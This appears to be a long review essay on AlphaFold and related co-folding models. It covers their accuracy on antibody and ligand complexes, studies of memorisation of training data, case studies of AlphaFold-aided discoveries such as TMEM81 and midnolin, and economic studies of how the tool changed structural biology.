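Predicting antibody complexes takes far more computing than predicting other complexes. Abramson and colleagues found that accuracy was still rising at 1,000 seeds, or 5,000 predicted structures per complex, with no comparable gain for other kinds of molecule. According to *What does AlphaFold3 learn about antigen and nanobody docking*, the published success rate with 1,000 seeds is 60%. Its own test took the top-ranked structure from one seed, as an ordinary user might, and found success rates of 38.1% for antibodies and 31.4% for nanobodies, which are small single-domain antibodies. Some of that gap may come from different test cases. In another comparison, *ProteinDock* reports 53.8% for antibody complexes and 76.2% for other protein complexes, though only 26 of the cases were antibodies.

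The blind tests show how much people still contribute. In the 2020 CASP round, the leading groups mostly predicted assemblies by combining templates with docking. The 2022 round included 41 assemblies, the largest blind test of its kind up to then, according to *Enhancing alphafold-multimer-based protein complex structure prediction with MULTICOM in CASP15*. Interface accuracy rose by more than in any previous round, as groups built on AlphaFold-Multimer. Results were worse for large assemblies and those with a weak evolutionary signal.

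Progress was slower in 2024. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy, and calls the prediction of complexes unsolved. Most groups ran AlphaFold-Multimer or AlphaFold 3. The best groups clearly outperformed the default versions by improving the alignments, using only parts of some sequences as input, and generating and ranking huge numbers of models. MULTICOM and Kiharalab led on the quality of their best models, but had a smaller advantage in choosing which model to submit first.

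According to the winners' own account, as reported by Mao and Yang, the Nankai–Tianjin team came first in the 2026 round in predicting the number of copies, in immune complexes and in the combined ranking for protein complexes. On complexes of proteins with nucleic acids, it came first only among servers. The ranking doesn't show how many antibody complexes the team predicted correctly.

### Grading drug predictions by similarity to the training data

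The accuracy figures for ligands are hard to interpret without knowing how closely the test cases resemble the training data. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses to measure this. They tested AlphaFold 3 and three models of similar design from other developers, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix. All four are co-folding models, which predict a protein and its partners together. The benchmark has 2,600 high-quality protein–ligand complexes, all newer than the models' training cut-off of 30 September 2021.

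For each test complex, the team searched the training data for the most similar complex. They calculated similarity by multiplying the share of the pocket that the two proteins have in common by SuCOS, a measure of how much the two ligands overlap in volume and in the position of their chemical features. If a training complex shares 80% of the pocket and its ligand has a SuCOS of 50%, the similarity is 40 out of 100. A prediction counted as correct if it placed the ligand within 2 ångströms RMSD and scored above 0.8 on lDDT, which measures the accuracy of the distances between ligand and protein.

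All four models became steadily less accurate as similarity fell. AlphaFold 3 was slightly ahead, but the trend was the same. Škrinjar and colleagues then looked for other explanations:

- **Harder physics.** They used a conventional docking program to put each ligand back into its own experimental structure. It did about equally well at all levels of similarity, so the unfamiliar complexes were not physically harder.
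- **Poor choice among samples.** Picking the best of 25 structures, using the known answer, raised the scores but left the trend in place.
- **The wrong pocket.** The models usually found the right pocket and predicted its shape well. They failed mainly on the position of the ligand inside it.
- **Too little data.** Boltz-2, a later version of Boltz-1, trained on more than 25,000 additional PDB entries. It was no better on unfamiliar complexes, although the larger archive left fewer of them.

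The team also tested a method that copied the ligand's position from the closest training complex and made small adjustments. When the two complexes were very similar, this method came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy, especially when the team judged it by RMSD alone. The method had an unfair advantage, because the team used the true answer to find the closest complex. Still, the result shows that a correct prediction in a familiar case doesn't require much knowledge of how molecules bind.

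About 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters have a similarity above 50, so AlphaFold 3's 80.5% mostly measures its performance on familiar cases. The usual safeguard is to leave out proteins that share more than 40% of their sequence, but this misses many proteins that have the same pocket and hold their ligands in the same way. This may also affect the finding that AlphaFold-Multimer's accuracy barely depended on similarity, since Evans and colleagues compared sequences rather than the shapes of interfaces.

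Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models "largely memorize ligand poses from their training data." By the definitions used so far, their main result shows interpolation rather than memorisation. Some of their individual examples do look like memorisation. In one, all four models placed a group of atoms with the wrong handedness, perhaps copying a similar group in the closest training complex.

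### Changing the binding pocket

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested memorisation more directly by changing the input so that the original answer should no longer be right. Their main example was CDK2, a human enzyme whose complex with ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy, was in the models' training data. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged residues help hold it in CDK2's pocket.

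They chose the 11 residues whose side chains lay within 3.5 ångströms of ATP and replaced them in three ways. One version made all 11 into glycine, which has almost no side chain. Another made them all into phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily and should fill the pocket. The last gave each residue a replacement with very different properties, chosen by the Miyata distance between amino acids i and j:

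d_ij = √[(Δp/σ_p)² + (Δv/σ_v)²]

Here Δp is the difference in polarity, Δv is the difference in volume, and the σ terms put the two on a common scale. For example, a small, polar residue became a large, oily one. The team ran AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom, the Baker laboratory's co-folding model. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

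| Pocket | ATP bound in simulation | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61% | All four models place ATP in the pocket |
| All glycine | 42% | All four keep ATP in much the same place |
| All phenylalanine | 0% | Two models keep ATP fully inside, and the others move it but still favour the pocket |
| Dissimilar residues | 0% | ATP generally stays at the original site |

The glycine result is weak evidence, because the simulation also left ATP bound much of the time. The other two results are much stronger, particularly because some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. Masters and colleagues repeated the test on MEK1, an enzyme with a bound inhibitor that was not in the training data, and three of the four models again barely moved the inhibitor.

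They then applied the same changes to 285 complexes with AlphaFold 3. Among its high-confidence predictions, 78% placed the ligand correctly before any change. After the changes disrupted the pocket, 42% to 52% still placed it there, depending on the type of change.

The models did respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which removes its ability to hydrogen-bond, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of the pocket. The simulations put the probability of binding at only 6% after two methyl groups, so AlphaFold 3 should have moved it out sooner. When they replaced ATP's negative charges with positive ones, AlphaFold 3 partly displaced the molecule, but only after they added the last positive charge.

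Masters and colleagues suggest that the alignment probably stays the same after the mutations. As with single mutations, a network could then make this mistake without having memorised a particular structure. The training data have a similar gap, because PDB entries with a ligand show one that bound. AlphaFold 3 has to place every molecule it receives, so its output for a molecule that doesn't bind may show where it would sit if it did.

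These explanations weaken the test as evidence of memorisation, but the failure still matters for drug design. Chemists change a molecule slightly to see whether it binds better or worse, and a model that predicts much the same structure either way can't help them choose. No laboratory tested the altered proteins in this study, so the conclusion that ATP would leave the pocket rests on the simulations and basic chemistry.

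Memorisation may also affect predictions of protein complexes. Chakravarty and colleagues describe MP20, a protein from the lens of the human eye, whose copies stack on top of each other in an arrangement that had not been seen in the PDB. AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 put the copies side by side, like those of a related protein that was probably in their training data.

### Replies to the memorisation findings

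Before these tests, Abramson and colleagues argued that AlphaFold 3 generalises well across kinds of interaction. Their best evidence is its improvement on antibodies, which they take to suggest that the network can model the chemistry and physics of binding without relying on alignments. Coevolution can't explain that improvement, but similarity to known antibody complexes might explain some of it. They excluded close matches by sequence, but that kind of filter proved too loose for ligands.

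The most direct counterevidence comes from *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, which tested models on 551 complexes of Mac1, an enzyme from the virus that causes COVID-19. It concludes that co-folding can accurately predict how ligands unlike those in the training data bind. AlphaFold 3 put the centre of the ligand within 2.5 ångströms of the right place in 92% of the 489 structures compared, and the docking program DOCK3.7 did so in 80%. Docking started from a structure of the enzyme with another inhibitor bound, while AlphaFold 3 needed only the enzyme's sequence.

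This is good evidence that AlphaFold 3 is useful to chemists working on a known target. It is weaker evidence that the model predicts the exact pose, because a ligand can have its centre in the right place and still point the wrong way. All the complexes also involve one enzyme, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar proteins. Škrinjar and colleagues also found that the models usually locate the pocket, so the two studies conflict mainly over how well the models then position an unfamiliar ligand.

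Other developers have changed their models in response. Boltz-1x, a variant of Boltz-1, uses approximate physical forces to steer the diffusion steps. This fixed most of the overlaps and handedness errors, but accuracy still fell as structures differed more from the training data. According to Škrinjar and colleagues, only Protenix's developers had listed memorisation as an expected limitation of their model. The developers of OpenFold3 and two other models have since used Runs N' Poses to look for it.

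### The 2026 database expansion and AlphaFold 3's successors

In 2026 the AlphaFold database, which had held only single chains, began to include complexes. The Scientist reports that Google DeepMind, the chip maker NVIDIA, EMBL-EBI and Martin Steinegger's group at Seoul National University predicted almost 31 million of them. They added the roughly 1.8 million (about 6%) that they judged high-confidence, all of them pairs of identical proteins. They classed the rest as low-confidence or still under analysis.

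The first release favours pairs of identical proteins, which are easier to predict because one alignment covers both sides of the interface. The confidence ratings are the model's own estimates of its accuracy. Sameer Velankar, who leads the database team at EMBL-EBI, cautions that the structures may not show exactly how two proteins interact. Users can report errors. The collection is probably most useful for comparing how the same protein pairs up in many species.

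By mid-2026, outside groups were doing much of the further development of AlphaFold. Randolph reports that Google DeepMind had dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team and that some members had moved to Isomorphic Labs. Masters and colleagues describe Chai-1 and Boltz-1 as open-source models that roughly match AlphaFold 3's accuracy on standard tests. Outsiders found the memorisation problem by running such models on altered inputs.

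Isomorphic Labs has not released its newest model, which the headline of another Scientific American article, linked by Randolph, likens to "an AlphaFold 4." Outside researchers therefore cannot test how its accuracy depends on similarity to its training data, or whether its predictions change when a binding pocket is destroyed. For now, only the company's own claims are available for judging its accuracy on unfamiliar drugs.

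## When a prediction becomes a discovery

A discovery here means a true claim that nobody knew before and that evidence has since established. AlphaFold's output is a list of atom positions with estimates of their error, so somebody first has to turn it into a claim. "This protein has this shape" is incomplete, because the protein may take the predicted shape only when bound to a haem group or a partner. A biologist has to add the conditions under which the protein takes that shape and how accurate the prediction is.

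Most such claims are new. Laboratories have determined the structures of far fewer than 1% of proteins with known sequences, so almost any entry in the AlphaFold database describes a structure nobody had measured. One exception is SPACA6, a protein on human sperm. According to *SPACA6 ectodomain structure reveals a conserved superfamily of gamete fusion-associated proteins*, a laboratory solved its structure shortly before the database appeared, and the prediction differed from it by only 1.1 ångströms. The close match was good evidence of AlphaFold's accuracy, but the prediction told the laboratory little new about SPACA6.

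Whether a claim is true depends partly on how precise it is. A predicted structure can have a domain's fold right but a side chain pointing the wrong way.

Evidence is the hardest condition to meet. For most entries in the database, the only evidence is that AlphaFold's confident predictions have usually been right for proteins whose structures laboratories solved later.

### Having an idea and justifying it

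Since Hans Reichenbach in 1938, philosophers of science have separated the context of discovery, in which researchers come up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which they show that it is right. "Discovery" in the first phrase means only having the idea, which is less than the definition above requires. An idea that comes from a dream or a lucky guess is no less credible, as long as the evidence for it doesn't depend on where it came from.

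Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies this distinction to neural networks. Networks are opaque, he explains, because reading their weights doesn't tell us what rules the weights add up to. This opacity is a problem if scientists treat the output as a finding, because they then need to examine the reasons behind it, which are hidden in the network. His example is the first AlphaFold. The opacity does no harm if scientists only use the output to decide what to investigate, because they justify the result in some other way.

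One case comes from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometry and an algebraic quantity called its signature, so they trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They worked out which three measurements mattered most, guessed a formula, found counterexamples, corrected the formula and proved it. The network does not appear in the proof, so the proof would be equally valid if the idea had come from somewhere else.

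Duede accepts that a network's accuracy on test cases supports its other outputs, but thinks this support falls short of what most disciplines require. A defender of AlphaFold could reply that scientists used thermometers long before they had a good theory of heat, because the readings were reliable. AlphaFold's blind-test results give the same kind of reason to trust its predictions.

This reply is fair for ordinary proteins but weaker for unusual ones. AlphaFold's accuracy has been measured on the kinds of proteins whose structures laboratories deposit, and it makes more mistakes on proteins that differ from their relatives. New results about those proteins would often be the most interesting.

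### The nuclear pore complex

The nuclear pore complex is a very large assembly of proteins that lets molecules in and out of a cell's nucleus. Cell biologists had been trying to find out how it is built for decades before AlphaFold. *Proteomics Impact on Cell Biology to Resolve Cell Structure and Function* describes more than 30 years of progress, including Rout and Blobel's isolation of the complex from yeast in 1993. Researchers later identified 174 proteins in the isolated material and concluded that 30 of them were part of the pore.

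Electron microscopes gave researchers maps of the assembled nuclear pore, but many were too blurred to show individual atoms. In *8 Å structure of the outer rings*, Tai, Zhu and colleagues (2022) combined one such map, from the frog *Xenopus laevis*, with AlphaFold 2 predictions. At a resolution of 8 ångströms, a helix looks like a rod and side chains are invisible, so researchers need a detailed model of each protein to fit into the map. *Frontiers in integrative structural modeling of macromolecular assemblies*, a review, notes that several recent studies of the pore used AlphaFold models for this.

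The map shows where each protein sits and roughly tests the model, because a badly wrong shape won't fit. By combining the map and the model, biologists learned much more about the pore's rigid scaffold, but they still know much less about its FG-nucleoporins, the disordered proteins that help control what passes through. *Unveiling the complexity* credits AlphaFold with helping to solve the scaffold but says that such models are not yet fully applicable to these proteins. In this discovery, AlphaFold answered many small questions within a large one that people had been asking for years.

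### TMEM81 and fertilisation

In mammals, a sperm attaches to an egg when the sperm protein IZUMO1 binds the egg protein JUNO. Biologists had deleted genes in mice and found that several other proteins, including SPACA6, were also essential to fertilization, but they didn't know how these proteins worked together. Any complex they formed might be short-lived and therefore hard to isolate.

In *Deep learning insights into the architecture of the mammalian egg-sperm fusion synapse*, Elofsson, Han and colleagues (2024) searched a database of predicted structures for proteins shaped like IZUMO1 and SPACA6. They found TMEM81, which shares only 16 to 27% of its sequence with its structural relatives. They then ran AlphaFold-Multimer on all 120 pairings of 15 egg and sperm proteins, including each protein with itself. After further modelling, they proposed a complex of five proteins: IZUMO1, SPACA6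 and TMEM81 from the sperm, and JUNO and CD9 from the egg.

They checked this proposal against facts that AlphaFold-Multimer had not received. In the predicted structure, the parts that anchor each protein face the correct cell. Ten sites where cells can attach sugar chains also stay clear of the places where the proteins touch, although one site on CD9 may not. The structure could have failed these checks, so they count as evidence, but many wrong arrangements would also pass them. The journal eLife's ratings of the paper include both "solid" and "incomplete."

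Elofsson and colleagues also found that AlphaFold-Multimer was about as confident about JUNO and IZUMO1 from mice as about the human pair, even though the mouse proteins bind so weakly that they separated in the laboratory. The researchers see this as an advantage, because the method may detect real complexes that are hard to isolate. But it also makes a high confidence score a poor guide to how strongly two proteins bind.

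Deneke, Blaha and colleagues (2024), in *A conserved fertilization complex bridges sperm and egg in vertebrates*, also started with AlphaFold-Multimer. They paired four sperm proteins known to matter for fertilization with about 1,400 other proteins made in the testis, for a total of roughly 5,600 pairs. The results suggested that Izumo1, Spaca6 and Tmem81 form a complex.

A hit in a screen of this size is weak evidence on its own. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of the 5,600 pairs really bind, and that the method flags 80% of the pairs that bind and 1% of those that don't. It would flag eight real pairs and about 56 false ones, so one hit in eight would be real. A method that is usually right can therefore still produce mostly false hits when real pairs are rare. Elofsson and colleagues kept their list to 15 proteins partly to avoid this problem.

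Deneke and colleagues then tested the prediction in the laboratory:

- They deleted the gene for Tmem81 in zebrafish and mice, and found that males of both species need it to be fertile.
- They pulled tagged proteins out of zebrafish sperm to see what came with them, and concluded that the three proteins interact. They reached the same conclusion for the human versions, which they produced in cultured cells.
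- They altered the amino acids where the predicted structure showed the proteins touching. From the fertility of fish with these changes, they concluded that the complex has to form for males to be fertile.
- They tested whether Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs, would stick to cells carrying the sperm proteins. It needed both Izumo1 and Spaca6, as the model had indicated.

Altering the contacts is the most convincing of these tests because it depends on details of the predicted structure. The gene deletions show that Tmem81 matters, but it could matter for some other reason.

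Biologists now had good evidence that the same three sperm proteins work together in fish and mammals, although the egg protein they bind is different. In *Beginning of life molecular lock and key of fertilisation found*, a statement from their institute, the IMP, the researchers say they were especially surprised that the two egg proteins are unrelated. The detailed model of how the three sperm proteins fit together is still a prediction. A later paper, *Sperm surface protein disulfide isomerase ERp57 is crucial for mammalian fertilization*, says only that experiments "suggest" such a complex, and that what happens after IZUMO1 binds JUNO remains largely unresolved.

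Elofsson and colleagues had published the same trio of sperm proteins earlier in 2024. If a discovery needs evidence that establishes it, they had a well-supported hypothesis, which Deneke and colleagues' experiments turned into a discovery.

### Midnolin and protein breakdown

Cells usually mark a protein for destruction by attaching ubiquitin, a small protein, to it. The proteasome, a large molecular machine, then breaks the marked protein down. But the proteasome also destroys some proteins that have no ubiquitin attached, and biologists didn't know how it gets hold of them. Gu, Nardone and colleagues (2023), in *The midnolin-proteasome pathway catches proteins for ubiquitination-independent degradation*, investigated this with proteins that cells make in a short burst after a stimulus and then quickly remove:

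1. They attached a fluorescent tag to two of these proteins, EGR1 and FosB. They then disabled genes across the whole genome and looked for cells in which the tagged proteins lasted longer. The top gene in both screens was the one for midnolin, a protein that biologists knew little about. AlphaFold played no part in this step.
2. They used AlphaFold to predict midnolin's structure. It had three well-defined regions: a domain that resembles ubiquitin, a long helix, and a domain formed by two separate stretches of the chain, which the team named the Catch domain.
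3. They made the two halves of the Catch domain as separate proteins and found that they bound each other. Replacing oily amino acids in the predicted core with a charged one stopped the binding, but changing amino acids on the predicted surface did not.
4. They used AlphaFold to predict how midnolin binds IRF4, a protein that some immune cells need. A loose stretch of IRF4 became a strand and completed a sheet in the Catch domain.
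5. They deleted that stretch, and midnolin no longer caused the breakdown of IRF4. When they attached the stretch to an unrelated fluorescent protein, midnolin caused the breakdown of that protein too.

The team also ran predictions for the 508 proteins that midnolin had destabilised most in another screen. In 205 of them (about 40%), AlphaFold predicted a strand that the Catch domain could hold. AlphaFold may have missed the strand in some of the other 303, and midnolin may affect others indirectly or bind them in some other way. Gu and colleagues deleted the predicted strand from several of the 205 and confirmed that midnolin no longer destabilised them. *Matrix stiffness induces midnolin-dependent lamin B1 degradation to control myoblast differentiation* later used the same combination of prediction and deletion for lamin B1.

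These experiments gave good evidence that midnolin catches strands, although nobody had measured the structure of the Catch domain. In *Structure-based engineering of the midnolin-proteasome pathway for targeted protein degradation* (2025), Wang, Zheng and colleagues imaged midnolin attached to the proteasome with electron microscopy. The images clearly showed the helix and the ubiquitin-like domain, each bound to a different part of the proteasome. In *Structural basis for the midnolin-proteasome pathway and its role in suppressing myeloma* (2025), Nardone also found that part of the helix binds the proteasome subunit RPN1. The Catch domain was too faint to trace in Wang and colleagues' images, so they roughly fitted an AlphaFold 3 model into the blurred region.

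They also replaced the Catch domain with a piece that binds β-catenin, a protein that promotes some cancers when it builds up in the nucleus. The altered midnolin destroyed β-catenin in the nuclei of cultured cells, as expected if the Catch domain holds the target.

Other laboratories dispute part of the original account. Gu and colleagues thought the proteasome could destroy midnolin itself without ubiquitin, but He, Lai and colleagues (2025) report the opposite in *Midnolin Ubiquitination is Required for its Proteasome‐Mediated Degradation*. The disagreement doesn't involve anything AlphaFold predicted.

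### A confident prediction that was wrong

AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 both predict with high confidence that the precursor of interleukin-18 has the structure of the mature protein, which is 36 residues shorter. Without an experiment, a biologist who trusted the confidence scores would have wrongly concluded that removing the 36 residues leaves the structure of the rest of the protein unchanged.

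A laboratory determined the precursor's structure by NMR and found that it differed from the prediction. The title of the resulting paper asks whether AlphaFold 2 can replace NMR for small proteins and ends with "Not so fast!" The experiment showed that the protein changes shape when it matures, which AlphaFold 2 had not predicted.

Chakravarty and colleagues describe a similar error with an ancestral protein related to regulators of transcription and translation. Its copies pair up in an arrangement unlike that of its relatives, but AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 both gave it the fold of a close relative. In both cases, researchers discovered that a protein differs from a similar one, but AlphaFold predicted that it doesn't.

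### Who or what makes the discovery

Some people may feel that a reliable prediction of an unknown structure is already a discovery, and Neptune is a good precedent. Astronomers had known since the 1820s that Uranus was not moving as expected, and in 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this. Johann Galle found Neptune near that position on his first night of searching, and most people give Le Verrier much of the credit. On this view, AlphaFold's correct predictions were discoveries from the start, and laboratories only confirmed them.

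The best objection is that Le Verrier later used the same kind of reasoning to explain oddities in Mercury's orbit, and predicted a planet, Vulcan, that does not exist. His success with Neptune made Vulcan more believable. Only observation could show which prediction was right. Similarly, only experiments could show that AlphaFold was right about the Catch domain's core and wrong about the precursor of interleukin-18.

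A more cautious view is that every prediction is a hypothesis until someone tests it. This view agrees with Duede's argument and with Terwilliger's advice to treat AlphaFold's predictions as very useful hypotheses. But it puts a wild guess in the same category as a confident prediction of a common fold. Experimental structures are also partly inferred, since someone has to fit atoms into a map, and crystallographers sometimes use AlphaFold's models to calculate that map.

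More surprising claims seem to need more evidence. If AlphaFold confidently predicts that a bacterial enzyme is a TIM barrel, like many of the enzyme's relatives, AlphaFold's track record may be enough to establish the fold. But a prediction of a new fold, or of a new partner for a sperm protein, needs its own test.

One could also credit the people, the archive and the model together. Jumper ends his Nobel slides by thanking the PDB, experimental biologists and the CASP community as well as his team. The nuclear pore work supports this view, since nobody could have worked out the scaffold from the predictions alone. But almost every modern discovery depends on many contributors. A crystallographer also relies on colleagues, instruments and earlier structures, so sharing the credit with everyone doesn't show what AlphaFold itself contributed.

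Without AlphaFold, Gu and colleagues would still have found midnolin through their genetic screens, but they would probably have needed much longer to find out how it catches its targets. AlphaFold mattered more for TMEM81. Two groups picked it out with the help of predicted structures, and its sequence differs so much from those of its relatives that an ordinary sequence search might well have missed it. In both cases, people chose the question and did the experiments that established the answer.

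The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry doesn't settle whether a prediction counts as a discovery. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave half of the prize to David Baker for computational protein design and the other half to Hassabis and Jumper for protein structure prediction. The second half recognizes a method, not any particular structure, and Alfred Nobel's will allows the chemistry prize to reward an improvement as well as a discovery.

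One claim about AlphaFold clearly meets all three conditions for a discovery. Before 2020, nobody knew that a network could learn from known structures and alignments to predict the structures of most single-domain proteins with close to experimental accuracy, and that year's CASP round established that it could. But this discovery is about what such networks can do, and the people at DeepMind made it.

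### Discovery without explanation

*From inference to prediction* (2026), a study of how machine learning is changing science, credits AlphaFold with solving the 50-year-old problem of protein structure prediction. It also notes that neural networks like AlphaFold are accurate but difficult to interpret, which conflicts with open science's aim of transparency. Someone might go further and argue that AlphaFold can't make discoveries because it gives a protein's structure without explaining how the protein folds.

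A discovery doesn't have to include an explanation. Physicists discovered in 1911 that some metals lose all electrical resistance when they are very cold, and didn't have a satisfactory explanation until 1957. AlphaFold's structures don't explain how proteins fold, but neither do X-ray structures, which show where the atoms are and not how they got there. If AlphaFold's structures can't be discoveries for this reason, neither can most of the entries in the Protein Data Bank.

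More importantly, a crystallographer who claims that a side chain points to the left can publish the density map so that others can check the claim. AlphaFold gives a confidence score, which estimates how likely the position is to be right but doesn't explain why. A biologist can look at the alignment for signs that two residues touch, but can't follow how the network got from the alignment to the final position of each atom. This brings back Duede's objection, and the usual solution is to find evidence outside the network, as Gu and Deneke and their colleagues did.

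A predicted structure can still help explain other things. Brain cells make a shortened version of FosB, called ΔFosB, which builds up for weeks after repeated doses of cocaine and may contribute to addiction. Biologists knew that ΔFosB lasts much longer than ordinary FosB but not why. ΔFosB lacks FosB's last 101 amino acids, and AlphaFold had predicted that this part can form strands that the protein midnolin can bind. Gu and colleagues then showed that midnolin binds ΔFosB only weakly and is less effective at promoting its breakdown.

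## How research changed after AlphaFold's release

TMEM81 and midnolin became known because predictions about them led to discoveries, and laboratories rarely publish predictions that don't. Such cases can't show how much AlphaFold changed biology as a whole. Several teams, mostly economists, have tried to measure that from records such as papers, patents and PDB entries. They broadly agree that laboratories did not cut back on experiments, but disagree about whether the experiments shifted towards unfamiliar proteins or away from them.

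### The database and its users

DeepMind and EMBL-EBI opened the AlphaFold database in July 2021 with about 360,000 predictions from 21 organisms, including nearly all human proteins. In December they added about 560,000 more, covering most of Swiss-Prot, the part of the UniProt sequence catalogue that curators check by hand. The total reached about 214 million in 2022. Biologists could look up a predicted structure for free, without running AlphaFold themselves.

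*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments had resolved only 17% of the residues in human proteins before AlphaFold 2. In 2021 DeepMind reported confident predictions (pLDDT above 70, the usual threshold) for 58% of human residues. Many of the others probably lie in disordered regions.

Before AlphaFold, programs had also used templates to build structures called homology models. Akdel, Pires and colleagues (2022) compared the new database with a large collection of these models for 11 species in *A structural biology community assessment of AlphaFold2 applications*. On average, AlphaFold 2 covered an additional 44% of residues. About half of these, or roughly 25% of all residues, had a pLDDT above 70, which indicates a confident prediction.

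The gain over other neural networks was smaller. Akdel and colleagues also compared AlphaFold 2's models of 3,035 human protein regions with those an earlier network, trRosetta, had produced for the same domain families. In about half of the comparisons, the two models differed by less than 2 ångströms, so the older model was probably already good for those domains.

The predictions also go out of date. DeepMind took the sequences from UniProt's April 2021 release, and curators have since corrected some of them. Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025) found in *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* that 631 of the 20,504 full-length human entries, about 3%, conflicted with the June 2025 release. Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* an update that brought the database closer to the current UniProt catalogue. According to *The 2026 Nucleic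 Acids Research database issue*, the update also added variant forms of proteins and the alignments used to make the predictions.

Most of the user figures come from Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), written by three Google DeepMind employees, reports 1.34 million unique visitors from more than 190 countries. An undated Google DeepMind page gives a figure of over 2 million researchers. Website visitor counts usually don't distinguish researchers from students or show whether either used a structure for anything.

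Citation counts for AlphaFold vary by source. Google DeepMind (2025) reported more than 35,000 citing papers in November 2025. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that by April 2026 Google Scholar listed more than 47,000 for the 2021 AlphaFold 2 paper alone, many of them from people working on similar algorithms. Google DeepMind also claims that over 200,000 papers "incorporated elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methodology." That number is consistent with an outside estimate of 218,000, but fewer than 41,000 papers in the same analysis cite AlphaFold 2 directly. Most of the 218,000 must therefore have drawn on AlphaFold indirectly, through other papers, sometimes several steps removed.

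### Comparing scientists who use AlphaFold with those who don't

The estimate of 218,000 comes from the largest evaluation so far, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*. They did the work for the Innovation Growth Lab, which acknowledges support from Google DeepMind and says it kept full control of the method and the report. They linked about 5 million papers, clinical articles, patents and protein structures, and traced which ones cited AlphaFold 2 directly or through other papers. Their totals are not entirely consistent, since the summary gives 550,000 linked papers while the findings give nearly 41,000 direct and 640,000 indirect ones.

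They then compared scientists whose work built on AlphaFold 2 with scientists in ordinary structural biology, and with scientists who had adopted other recent advances of similar prominence, some based on AI and some not. To make the groups comparable, they matched researchers who had similar records before adoption.

AlphaFold 2's users submitted experimental structures to the PDB at a rate 45–49% higher than the baseline, a larger difference than users of the other advances showed. Their structures also tended to be less similar to known ones and had poorer resolution. The 45–49% figure covers all submissions, although Google DeepMind's summary describes an increase in "novel" structures.

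The other differences were smaller. Individual researchers published 2.5% more papers and laboratories 5.1% more, though the increase for laboratories was only marginally significant. Papers that built on AlphaFold 2 received 28.9% more citations. Users of the other advances had roughly the same gains on both measures, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from the kind of scientist who adopts new methods early.

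That possibility is the main weakness of comparing users with non-users. For example, two laboratories might each deposit four structures a year. One then wins a large grant and buys an electron microscope, which would raise its output to six structures a year even without AlphaFold. Because it has staff to spare, it also tries AlphaFold. In a comparison of the two, AlphaFold would appear to have increased output by 50%, although it had no effect. Matching the laboratories by their past records wouldn't help, because those records were the same.

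There are good reasons to think that users differed from non-users. Hill and Stein cite a study by Yu, which found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold 2. The measure of use adds to the problem. Scientists count as users once they publish a paper that cites AlphaFold or a paper linked to it, so those who publish more have more chances to be counted. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson accept that they can't rule out differences in resources or strategy, and that counting citations probably overstates day-to-day use of the tool.

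AlphaFold may also have changed whom structural biologists work with. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) estimates that AlphaFold's effect on their collaboration with computer scientists shrank between 2022 and 2024. The paper attributes this to tutorials and simpler tools making expert help less necessary. It also mentions AlphaFold 3's web server, but the server opened only in May 2024, too late to explain most of the decline.

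### Whether experiments shrank, grew or moved

Hill and Stein found that laboratories deposited structures at about the same rate after AlphaFold's release in July 2021 as before, or slightly faster, which suggests that predictions did not replace experiments. They used 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024, left out proteins from the COVID-19 virus, and counted batches of near-identical entries only once. Laboratories weren't just finishing old projects, because more than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release. The structures also appeared in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* as often as before.

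One explanation is that experimenters prefer to keep doing the work they were trained to do, even if the results are now less useful. Hill and Stein think the continued interest of leading journals is evidence against this, though not conclusive. A better explanation is that experiments provide information that predictions don't, such as the shape a protein takes when a particular drug binds to it.

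AlphaFold also made some experiments easier. Molecular replacement, the technique used to solve Af1503, needs a model that resembles the protein in the crystal. Before 2021 that model nearly always came from an earlier experiment, so the technique was hard to use on proteins with no solved relative. Just under half of the crystal structures of proteins with no detectable relative in the PDB were solved by molecular replacement before AlphaFold's release, and the share rose by 21 percentage points afterwards. By early 2024, more than half of the structures that lacked a close relative and reported a starting model had started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of those with a close relative.

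This is the clearest evidence that AlphaFold itself changed laboratory practice. The change began when the predictions appeared and was largest where they were most needed. The PDB entries also list the models that laboratories used.

Three teams have asked whether laboratories also chose different proteins. Hill and Stein measured the average pLDDT of AlphaFold's predictions for the proteins that laboratories were solving. The average should have fallen if experimenters were leaving the easy proteins to AlphaFold, but it fell by only one point, which is negligible next to a standard deviation of more than ten. They note that another economist, Qian, found a move away from very well-predicted proteins within narrow classes.

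Mohnen and Gans followed 530,495 Swiss-Prot proteins from 2017 to 2025 and compared them by AlphaFold coverage, the share of a protein's residues with a pLDDT of at least 70. They estimate that AlphaFold 2 raised deposits of experimental structures by 41% for a fully covered protein. The increase came from proteins that already had an experimental structure, for which deposits rose by 64%. The number of first structures for unsolved proteins did not increase, and the ones laboratories produced tended to be for proteins close to solved ones.

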